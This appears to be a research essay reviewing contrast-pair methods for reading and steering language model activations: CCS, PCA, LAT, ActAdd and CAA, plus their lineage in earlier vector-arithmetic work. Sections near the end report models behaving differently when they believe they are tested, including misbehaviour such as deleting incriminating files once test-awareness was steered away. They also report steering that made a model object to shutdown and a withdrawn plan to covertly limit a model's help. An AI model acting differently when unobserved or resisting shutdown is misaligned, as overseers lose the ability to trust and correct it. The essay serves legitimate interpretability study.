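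PCA does not match CCS exactly. In CCS, the sigmoid limits how much any one pair can contribute, because once the outputs are close to 0 and 1, pushing them further barely lowers the loss. PCA has no such limit, so a few extreme pairs can pull the top component towards them. PCA should be safer in another respect, because it keeps the length of θ fixed, while CCS can lengthen θ until even a tiny difference produces confident outputs. The faint trace of "Yes" and "No" that Huben described, ±0.02 after centring, could therefore satisfy the CCS loss, but it would add so little variance that it would not normally determine PCA's top component. Both points follow from the formulas, but it would take an experiment to show how much they matter in practice.

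PCA gets its consistency term entirely from the subtraction within each pair. If a researcher ran PCA on the same centred texts without pairing them, only the confidence term would remain. So although one could take the identity as a defence of CCS, because it shows that PCA used consistency all along, the pairs already supply the consistency condition and the CCS loss repeats it. This goes a step further than Emmons did, and it is probably the best argument that the pairs were the valuable part. It also fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS stayed accurate on five datasets without its explicit consistency term.

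### Agreement between CCS and PCA

Two methods with similar average accuracy could be right about different questions, so Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. Two unrelated methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of yes/no questions, or 68% if both were 80% accurate. In every case the researchers examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts. The researchers took this as support for Emmons and as a sign that the consistency condition "does not do much".

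Independence is a weak baseline, however, because some questions are harder than others, and two methods that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same ones even if they use different directions. The agreement between CCS and a probe trained with labels would be a more informative comparison. Farquhar and colleagues also describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, which the identity contradicts. They suggest that results may carry over to future unsupervised methods because two methods with such different motivations behave alike, but CCS and PCA are more similar than their motivations imply.

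CCS and PCA do not always agree. With the anti-capitalist version of Alice, many CCS runs followed Alice's opinion about companies, while PCA mostly did not. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues note that PCA and k-means did well on Chinchilla's activations and varied less between random starts than CCS did. The CCS loss may therefore add nothing on that model except variation between runs.

Neither Burns nor Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the CCS paper, appears to have said publicly which part of the method they think has lasted. The paper treats the success of PCA as evidence that truth is a prominent feature inside models, and so easy to find, rather than as a sign that the loss was unnecessary. The two readings are compatible, because pairs help only if the model represents the difference between true and false answers strongly enough for it to stand out once everything else has cancelled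 out.

If the accuracy comes from the pairs, so do some of the failures. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means picked up the distinction between "Banana" and "Shed" without using the CCS loss. The full title of *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* adds "(and Other Contrast-Pair-Based Unsupervised Methods)", and the simplified model shows why imbalance should hurt PCA too. If "Yes" is right for a share q of the questions, the variance that truth contributes to the differences is 4q(1 − q) times its value in a balanced set. This factor is 0.64 when q is 80% and 0.36 when q is 90%, so at 90% another feature needs only a little over a third of truth's balanced-set variance to become the top component.

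### Linear artificial tomography

Emmons advised anyone building on CCS to start with PCA on pair differences, which is simple, well understood and able to return several directions instead of one. He also hoped that more researchers would develop methods resembling contrast pairs, and thought that academic machine learning undervalues such contributions compared with new loss functions. His argument concerned the accuracy of CCS, but one could extend it to claim that the pairs are also why later methods worked. The obvious evidence for that larger claim appeared five months later.

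*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., October 2023) proposed reading and changing models' behaviour through directions in their activations. Its reading method was named linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. In its usual form, LAT applies PCA to differences between activations, as Emmons had recommended. This resemblance does not show that LAT came from CCS or from Emmons. The paper's summary of earlier work describes CCS as a method that enforces logical consistency and doesn't mention its pairs.

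LAT begins with a set of texts and a template that prompts the model to consider the concept of interest. For truthfulness, the template opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", then gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The template is meant to make the model compute something about truthfulness by the time it reaches the end, so the model doesn't need to complete the sentence.

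The researcher then records one activation for each text. In models trained to predict the next token, this is normally the activation at the last token of the template, just before the model would output its judgement. In models trained to fill in masked words, it is the activation at the word that names the concept, such as "plausibility".

Next, the researcher groups the texts into pairs, usually 5 to 128 of them, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and scales every difference to the same length. By default the pairing is random, so two paired texts may have little in common. The researcher then runs PCA on the differences, and Zou and colleagues call the top component the reading vector. To score a new text, the researcher measures how far its activation falls along that vector.

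A variant of LAT reads what a model is doing instead of how it judges a text. For honesty, the researcher gives the model the same statement twice, first with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and then with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one, and subtracts the dishonest activations from the honest ones at each token of the statement. The differences all point roughly the same way. PCA subtracts the average before finding the main directions of variation, so it would remove the honesty difference too. LAT avoids this by reversing the sign of every second difference, which brings the average close to zero and makes the contrast between honest and dishonest the main source of variation.

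PCA finds a line but doesn't identify which end means "true", and it has to run separately at each layer of the model. LAT uses a small set of labelled examples to identify the "true" end and choose a layer. Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it finds the line without labels. Burns and colleagues also used labels to identify the "true" end, but they generally fixed the layer in advance.

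### What LAT achieved on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues tested LAT on the version of TruthfulQA in which a model must pick the one true answer from several. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of open chat models from Meta. To find the direction, they tried three small sets of texts: 50 examples from a set of science exam questions, five examples written by one of the models, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer.

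"Representation Engineering" compares LAT with two methods that use the model's output. The standard method takes the answer the model rates most probable. The other prompts the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-point scale from "Very low" to "Very high", then averages the ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

| Model size (parameters) | Most probable answer (%) | Model's own rating (%) | LAT, range over the three sets (%) |
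|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.8–60.7 |

LAT beat the standard method by a wide margin at every model size and found the direction with as few as five examples. But much of that margin disappears when the baseline is the model's own rating of the answers. On the largest model, asking about truthfulness raised accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, closing about three quarters of the gap to LAT. On the middle-sized model, LAT with the exam questions did slightly worse than asking the model. The LAT template also asks about the amount of truthfulness, so some of its advantage over the standard method probably comes from the question rather than from PCA or taking differences.

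The choice of layer also mattered. On the middle model, with the six sample questions, LAT averaged 54.2% at the layer chosen using the labelled examples and 64.2% at the best layer. This ten-point difference is far larger than the difference between CCS and its alternatives.

On five other question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which shows the model some solved examples before the question. Averaged over three sizes of the ordinary LLaMA-2 models, LAT scored 0.8 to 10.8 points higher on all five. They add that a small fraction of runs did much worse than the average because the few texts in the sample happened to share a superficial feature, which the top component picked up. This is the same problem as the distractor, except that the shared feature arose by chance.

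### The comparison with CCS

The most direct evidence that LAT improves on CCS comes from one model, DeBERTa. Zou and colleagues ran LAT on six datasets and compared the results with the CCS accuracies reported by Burns and colleagues.

| Dataset | CCS (%) | LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61 | 90 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82 | 90 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 67 | 77 |
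| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 68 | 70 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 52 | 70 |
| Story Cloze (the likelier ending of a story) | 86 | 97 |
| Average | 69 | 82 |

PCA on pair differences probably does not explain LAT's 13-point lead, so the lead is not strong support for Emmons's advice to drop the loss, keep the differences, and run PCA. Burns and colleagues had already run PCA on pair differences on the same DeBERTa model. It averaged 77.0% over their ten datasets, slightly below the 78.5% of CCS. If replacing the loss with PCA were worth 13 points, some of that gain should have appeared in their results. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because LAT's lead is an average over different datasets.

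The six datasets also exclude the four on sentiment and topic, where CCS was strong. If the CCS figures in the two papers match, CCS must have averaged about 92% on those four, so LAT could not have gained 13 points there.

LAT differed from CCS in other ways. It used templates that named the relevant concept, such as the plausibility of a story's ending, instead of the ordinary task prompts used by Burns and colleagues. CCS read the last token at the last layer, whereas LAT read the token that names the concept and, in its standard procedure, uses labels to choose the layer. LAT also compares randomly paired texts by default, rather than two answers to the same question.

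Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that the choice of which token to read can matter a lot. They added a sentence to the TruthfulQA prompts in which the user guesses, at random, how truthful the answer is. On the smallest chat model, this lowered LAT's accuracy at the last token from 53.9% to 37.9%. When they read the middle part of the word "truthfulness" instead, accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. Both readings used the same model and PCA.

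Researchers could separate these explanations by training the CCS loss on the activations that LAT uses, or by running PCA on Burns's pairs with LAT's templates and token positions. If CCS did as well as PCA on LAT's activations, the lead would come from the templates and the choice of token and layer. That result would still fit Emmons's broader point that data setup often matters more than the training loss, but it would not show that contrast pairs in particular were responsible.

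## The case that steering vectors succeed for other reasons

LAT reads a model's activations, as CCS does. Most later methods that contrast texts also change the activations to alter what the model writes, and their connection to CCS is easier to doubt. CCS had to identify which of two answers is true when nobody could check the result. A researcher who builds a steering vector chooses the difference in advance, knows which text has it, and can see whether the output changes. A working vector is therefore little evidence that a search without labels would have found the same direction. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, but most of the evidence for it comes from the papers on steering.

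### One pair of prompts

The simplest method, activation addition (ActAdd), makes a steering vector from two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*). The researcher pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer for every token. The steering vector is the "Love" activations minus the "Hate" activations at each token position.

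The researcher then runs the prompt that the model is to continue, such as "I hate you because", as far as the same layer. There the researcher multiplies the vector by a constant c and adds it to the activations at the start of the prompt:

h → h + c(h⁺ − h⁻)

The remaining layers run as usual. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a change at the start of the prompt can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Without steering, the model continued this prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

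The added vectors can be very large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked on GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, with c = 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the existing activations. To check that the direction mattered and not just the size, Turner and colleagues added random vectors as long as the anger vector is at c = 1. These had little visible effect on the text, although they shifted next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. Random vectors ten times longer changed the text noticeably but left it about as coherent as before.

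Turner and colleagues also used "Love" minus "Hate" to make a model less toxic. They had OPT, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, continue 1,000 openings from a collection designed to test for toxic continuations, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Steering lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112, about a sixth, while a prompting baseline raised it to 0.200. Steering also made the text less fluent (disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8) and slightly less relevant to the opening. On LLaMA-3, a newer model, steering lowered toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108, so replacing OPT with an unsteered LLaMA-3 would have reduced toxicity almost as much as steering OPT.

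The vector had a larger effect on sentiment. When LLaMA-3 continued negative film reviews, the share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, though the disfluency score more than doubled.

It is less clear how much ActAdd depends on a well-matched pair. Turner and colleagues report that adding the activations of "Love" alone works less well, and in their example the model went on insulting the user. But they ran that example at layer 10, although they found this vector most effective at layer 6. In another experiment, the second prompt was only blank space. Adding the difference between "weddings" and a blank made GPT-2-XL write about weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. A blank is not a close match for "weddings", so a loose contrast can be enough for steering towards a topic.

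### Hundreds of labelled pairs

Two prompts can differ in accidental ways as well as the intended one. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces the effect of accidental differences by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The pairs come from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

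One behaviour is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let humans correct or change it. One question in the corrigibility data is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang and less formal language. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse. The researcher makes two copies of the question and its options, and ends one with "A" and the other with "B". Consenting is the corrigible answer, so the copy ending in "A" is the positive text. The researcher runs both copies through the model and subtracts the activation at "B" from the activation at "A".

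That difference reflects the behaviour, but it also reflects the fact that A and B are different letters. On a question where B is the corrigible answer, the researcher subtracts in the opposite order, so the letter difference changes sign while the corrigibility difference does not. If the corrigible answer is A about as often as B, averaging removes most of the letter difference. For N questions, the steering vector at a given layer is

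v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

where a is the activation at the answer letter. For corrigibility, N was 290.

A single letter can produce a vector for corrigibility because it commits the model to an answer. When Panickssery and colleagues had Llama 2 continue the text after the letter, it typically generated a justification for that answer. They also plotted the activations at each layer. The texts always separated by letter, but from about a third of the way through the model they also separated by behaviour. In the smaller model's refusal data, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10.

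To steer, the researcher multiplies v by a chosen number and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them with multipliers of 1 and −1. The effects were largest at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They measured these effects on the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used for testing, which may slightly inflate the results. The bias is probably small, since the best layers were similar for all the behaviours.

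The results below are for the larger model, steered at layer 13. Each figure is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. The last column shows the effect of a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that describes the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
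| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But both adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, the one that tells users what they want to hear. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions, which is hard to reconcile with the sycophancy result.

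The system prompt had a larger effect than the vector on three of the seven behaviours, and nearly as large an effect on corrigibility. The two methods can also be combined, which brought the probability of the corrigible answer to 0.93.

The survival instinct row may mean the opposite of what its name suggests, since a label only records which answers the researcher counted as positive. In the paper's example from the smaller model, adding this vector made the model accept a shutdown, and subtracting it made the model object.

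Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the smaller model's free-form answers from 0 to 10. By this measure, adding the sycophancy vector did increase sycophancy, from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal vector showed the reverse pattern in the same model, raising the probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89 but leaving the free-form rating at 4.62. Whether a vector appears to work can therefore depend on whether the test uses multiple-choice questions or free-form answers.

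They tested the larger model for side effects on MMLU, a broad exam, rewritten so that each question had two options. Without steering, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. With the vectors added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They describe the effect as minimal, which seems right for most of the vectors. But random guessing would average 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

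### One input, two instructions

Zou and colleagues, whose reading method was LAT, also tried several ways of steering. The most accurate used what they call a contrast vector. ActAdd and CAA compute a vector once and add it to every prompt, but this method computes a new one for each input. It runs the same question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", takes the difference between the activations, and adds it while the model processes the original question.

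"Representation Engineering" changes the activations at several layers, and a change at one layer affects the activations at the next. It therefore starts with the earliest layer and computes each later contrast vector with the previous changes in place. This takes more than three times as much computation as running the model normally. To avoid this, the paper also trains a small set of extra weights to imitate the effect of the contrast vectors, a method it calls LoRRA.

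The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA when the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The reading vector is a fixed direction found by LAT, and the ActAdd result comes from a variant that worked better than the original in the paper's tests.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model (%) | 13-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7 | 38.8 |
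| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The contrast vector improved the larger model by 18.1 points, while asking the model to be more truthful did not help. Much of the gain seems to come from fitting the vector to the question, since the fixed reading vector added only 6.5 points.

Contrast vectors complicate the claim that steering succeeds because it uses labels. The method doesn't need labels for which answers to the questions are true. The researcher only needs to know which instruction asks for the truth, and already knows this because they wrote both.

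### Recent use at Anthropic

Anthropic has used contrastive steering to investigate whether its Claude models behave well only because they recognize that they are being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a September 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety, describes four vectors, each built from a single pair of prompts, as in ActAdd. One pair is "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In another, one prompt describes the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as having a conversation with a user. A third pair contrasts a hypothetical situation with the current one. The fourth pair is less closely matched, because its positive prompt has an extra sentence about testing.

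Anthropic subtracted the activations at the final token of each pair and steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea of a test. It also steered the model with ten directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of learned features. It then tested the model on 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80% its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

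Every vector made such remarks less common. Some also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Ten random features from the autoencoder caused none, which suggests that the misbehaviour was not due to disruption alone. That comparison is weaker for the contrastive vectors, because Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the other autoencoder features but did not standardize the lengths of the contrastive vectors.

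The effect also varied by test, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent on a set of tasks about sabotaging research but staying at zero on a set about financial crime. Anthropic acknowledged that a vector might mix awareness of testing with something about ethics, in which case subtracting it would directly weaken good behaviour. It thought this unlikely because the prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct.

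Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a more careful design. An automated pipeline wrote sets of matched prompts for three concepts: recognizing a test, being under monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Anthropic also built control vectors from pairs with similar sentence structure but no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at the station and a train leaving it. These controls show the effect of steering with a contrast that has nothing to do with testing.

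Steering an early version of the model away from the three concepts reduced its remarks about evaluation and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in helping people who wanted to misuse the model. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

The same card describes a probe that Anthropic built from the mean difference in activations between prompts that presented a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without saying it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another tool, which translates activations into written descriptions. The steering vectors came from different prompts, so the two can't be compared directly, but the result fits the argument that successful steering is weak evidence of accurate reading.

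A change in behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic had seen similar effects in Claude Opus 4.6 and considered two explanations in a passage of the model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in real situations than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same in real situations. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which is right.

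Steering vectors also appeared briefly in plans for a product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would covertly limit the model's help with building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the methods included "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The plan shows that Anthropic considered steering practical enough for a commercial model, but it is not evidence for contrast pairs, since steering vectors can come from other sources.

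### What the later methods added

| Method | The two texts | What the researcher decides in advance | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | One question with two answers | Nothing about which answer is true | Agreement with known answers |
| ActAdd | Two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | Which prompt to steer towards | A change in the text |
| CAA | One multiple-choice question ending in A or B | Which letter matches the behaviour | A change in the model's choices and free-form answers |
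| Contrast vector | One input under two opposed instructions | Which instruction to steer towards | Higher accuracy on TruthfulQA |

In CAA, the researcher uses labels to specify the difference they want, which the CCS loss did not allow. The labels rule out features that vary independently of the labelled behaviour, but the vector may still include another feature that accompanies the behaviour throughout the data.

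Labels can also be useful without any contrast between activations. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on the same multiple-choice questions, training it to choose the answers that showed the behaviour. This raised the corrigibility rating of its free-form answers from 2.82 to 6.49, while adding the CAA vector raised it to 4.70. Fine-tuning had the larger effect on five of the seven behaviours, although it failed on sycophancy. A larger multiplier on the vector might have narrowed the gap, but these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the labelled questions, whichever method uses them.

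A probe can detect a property that the model never uses, whereas a steering vector works only if the rest of the network responds to it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction that represents utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it. A probe trained by logistic regression was the most accurate at judging which of two situations was better. They then cut 250 descriptions of situations off halfway and had the model complete them while steering it towards higher or lower utility. The logistic regression direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The mean difference performed best overall across their tests, which also included removing each direction to see whether accuracy fell.

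If the best direction for reading can be nearly useless for steering, then the accuracy of CCS is a poor guide to how well contrast pairs will steer a model. Likewise, CAA's effect on corrigibility does not show that its pairs would work for reading knowledge from a model.

Behavioural tests also allow trial and error. Turner and colleagues report trying contrast pairs until they found ones that worked, often within minutes. Panickssery and colleagues compared every layer, and Anthropic adjusted the strength of its vectors until they had a visible effect without making the output incoherent. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer has no such feedback. I think this is the strongest part of the case. Steering researchers can use an unreliable method productively because they can see and discard many of its failures.

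The case is weaker if it relies on labels alone, since contrast vectors work without the correct answers. In each steering method, the researcher chooses which way to steer the model and can then observe the result.

### The same design for a different goal

A defender of the pairs could accept all of this and reply that a method can change its goal while keeping an earlier method's data design. CAA uses labels to identify which text is positive, but it still relies on the pair to cancel out the subject of the question. Likewise, a behavioural test can show that a vector works, but not why it was a good candidate.

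Panickssery and colleagues give much the same reason for their design. They present CAA's use of "more closely paired contrastive prompts that differ by only a single token" as an advantage over the work of Zou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues themselves found that PCA on differences can work better when the two texts are alike except for the target concept. By 2025, researchers were describing the field partly in terms of contrasting inputs. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) say that representation engineering uses "samples of contrasting inputs" to detect and edit a model's representations of concepts.

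The reply is most convincing for CAA, because a researcher could use almost the same set of texts for CAA and CCS. Some of the CCS texts end with "choice 1" or "choice 2", and CAA's end with "A" or "B". The two methods then use the texts quite differently, since CAA keeps the average difference between the two groups of texts and CCS subtracts it.

The argument is less convincing for steering in general. Contrasting "weddings" with a blank prompt was enough to change the topic, and Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour with autoencoder features that did not come from pairs. Matched pairs are therefore useful for building a steering vector, but not necessary. The resemblance between CAA and CCS also does not show that one came from the other, because subtracting one group's activations from another's is a simple idea that several researchers could have reached separately or taken from earlier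 work.

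## The case that both methods descend from older work

Researchers were subtracting matched examples from each other long before CCS, using vectors for single words in 2013 and vectors for pictures of faces by 2015. If CCS and the steering methods both took the idea from this earlier work, then the steering methods did not borrow it from CCS, and their success does not vindicate CCS. Nobody seems to have argued this in full. Scott Emmons pointed out the closest precedent for CCS, and the ActAdd paper listed several for its own method, but neither drew this conclusion.

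The older work clearly came first, but it is harder to establish whether the later researchers got the idea from it, and the evidence differs from paper to paper.

### Ten pairs of words

A word embedding gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for a gender direction in an embedding with 300 numbers per word. They chose ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man and daughter/son, and ran PCA on the differences within the pairs.

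These differences all point roughly the same way, which causes the same problem for PCA as LAT's honesty differences do. LAT reverses the sign of every second difference, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each word the average of its own pair. For a pair of words a and b, this leaves

a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2

b − (a + b)/2 = −(a − b)/2

Each pair now contributes its difference once in each direction. The overall average is zero, and gender remains as a source of variation.

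The top component explained far more of the variance than any other. Ten vectors have at most ten components, so if the vectors were unrelated, each component would explain roughly a tenth of the variance. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this with sets of ten random vectors, and no component stood out in the same way.

They then used the direction to change the embedding. From words that ought to be neutral, such as most occupations, they removed the part that lies along the gender direction g, a vector of length one:

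w → w − (w·g)g

Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's analogies to be gender stereotypes before this change and 6% after it. One paper had both found a concept through PCA on pair differences and edited vectors along the resulting direction, seven years before *Representation Engineering* combined reading and control in language models.

Emmons, who argued that the pairs drive the accuracy of CCS, saw this as close to running PCA on contrast pairs, but he did not fully trust the results. Ten differences is a small set, and a plot that shows words separating by gender includes only some of the words, without explaining how the researchers chose them. He worried that they had picked favourable examples. The random vectors show that ten arbitrary vectors would not share a direction by chance, but not that ten other gendered pairs would have worked as well. These doubts hardly affect the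 question of priority, because the procedure was public in 2016, however well it worked.

### Words, faces and stripes

The best-known example of vector arithmetic is older still. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". They used the same arithmetic to correctly answer almost 40% of a set of analogy questions about grammar. ActAdd also takes the difference between a single pair and adds it to a new case, but it uses the activations of prompts instead of word vectors.

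Image researchers soon did the same with generative models, which turn a vector into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) took the vector for a smiling woman, subtracted one for a woman with a neutral expression, added one for a neutral man, and got a picture of a smiling man. The results were unstable with a single example of each kind, but averaging the vectors of three examples made them consistent. CAA later improved on ActAdd's single pair in the same way, by averaging over many pairs.

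White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed a "smile vector" by averaging the vectors of smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. Adding it made a face smile. This is the same quantity as the vector in CAA, because for two groups of equal size the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ − (1/N) Σ bᵢ

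White's smile vector also made faces less masculine, because women in the photographs smiled more often than men. White solved this by balancing men and women in both the smiling and non-smiling groups. CAA gets part of this balance automatically, because every question appears once in each of its two groups.

*Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch and colleagues, 2016) came closer to steering. It added an average difference to the activations of a network trained to recognize objects, not to edit images, and then searched for an image that would produce the new activations. This could make a face look older or give it glasses.

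Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), use labelled examples but no matched pairs. To find a direction for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups represents the concept. To test whether the network uses this direction, the researcher calculates whether a small step along it would raise the network's score for "zebra".

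Steering vectors for language models, like difference vectors, were already in the literature seven months before the CCS paper. In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters published vectors that made GPT-2 output a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They found each vector by gradient descent, a step-by-step search, rather than by comparing prompts. They could also change the sentiment of a sentence by adding and subtracting such vectors.

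### What the later papers cite

The descent from older work is best documented for ActAdd. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the ActAdd paper, begins its review of earlier research with smile vectors and word-vector arithmetic. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues credit Subramani and colleagues and another group as pioneers of steering through activations. They also trace the method to their own earlier experiments on a small network that moves through a maze. They recorded the network's activations for the same maze with and without a piece of cheese, and subtracted one from the other. Subtracting the resulting vector while the network ran made it behave as if the cheese were not there. The two mazes were matched like a contrast pair but contained no text.

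Turner and colleagues also cite the CCS paper, along with four other works, for the view that directions in activation space represent high-level properties and influence what a model writes. It is an odd citation for the claim about influence, because CCS only reads activations. They do not mention its pairs. Their table classifies earlier methods by where the steering vectors come from, and it lists only ActAdd under differences between prompt pairs. CCS had used such differences eight months earlier, but it falls outside the table because it used them for reading rather than steering.

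Zou and colleagues cite a wider range of work, including CCS, ActAdd, word-vector arithmetic and the study of gendered words. They summarize several methods for finding and editing concepts, then present their own as "Building on this line of work". They acknowledge a debt to these methods as a group, but do not say which one supplied which part of theirs.

"Representation Engineering" does not mention the pairs in CCS, but that omission does not settle whether LAT descends from CCS. The paper also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues only for showing that embeddings reflect gender bias, and does not mention that they ran PCA on pair differences, which is very close to what LAT does. If the first omission counts against descent from CCS, the second must count equally against descent from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

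One passage in the representation engineering paper does resemble CCS more than the older work. Zou and colleagues prefer unlabeled texts partly because they avoid the biases of human annotators, and they consider this important "when trying to extract superhuman representations". Burns had wanted to avoid labels for a similar reason, whereas the older work on words and faces dealt with properties that anyone could check. CCS may therefore have influenced the aim of LAT more than its mathematics.

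The two groups also had personal connections. Zou, Mazeika, Basart, Song and Hendrycks, who co-wrote the representation engineering paper, had previously created the MMLU exam with Burns and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the CCS paper. A sixth co-author of the representation engineering paper, Alex Mallen of the research group EleutherAI, worked on improving CCS. Contrast pairs could have reached the later paper most directly through Mallen, but these connections show only that this was possible.

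The origins of CAA are easier to trace. Panickssery and colleagues describe their technique as similar to ActAdd, and Alex Turner is an author of both papers. The other related work they name is by Zou and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, whose method steers models towards truthful answers. The CCS paper is not in the reference list of either the first version or the July 2024 revision, and Burns is listed only as a coauthor of MMLU.

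An early form of CAA appeared in the summer of 2023 in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a post by Panickssery, who was publishing as Nina Rimsky at the time. The method averaged activation differences over 5,000 pairs of texts. The texts in each pair shared a user description and a question, but one ended with the answer the user would like and the other with the opposite answer. Subtracting the resulting vector made Llama 2 more accurate on TruthfulQA. The post discusses whether models internally represent the truth, the question that CCS was meant to help answer, but does not mention CCS.

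CAA's pairs may resemble those of CCS because both methods drew on existing datasets. Burns and colleagues converted such datasets for CCS, and many of CAA's questions came from a collection that Anthropic had published in 2022 to test models' behaviour. Those questions already had two opposed options, and appending each in turn gives a matched pair. The two groups could therefore have arrived at nearly the same texts without either copying the other.

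### What a missing citation shows

CAA does not cite CCS, but this doesn't show that its authors were unaware of it. Turner, one of them, had coauthored the ActAdd paper, which cites CCS, a few months before CAA appeared. They may have left CCS out because they saw it as a method for reading knowledge and their subject was steering.

CCS could also have had an indirect influence. ActAdd and CAA both cite Li and colleagues, who had tried steering with a direction found by CCS as one of several alternatives. Their paper also connects CAA to the older work on images, because two of Li's coauthors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, had helped develop concept activation vectors.

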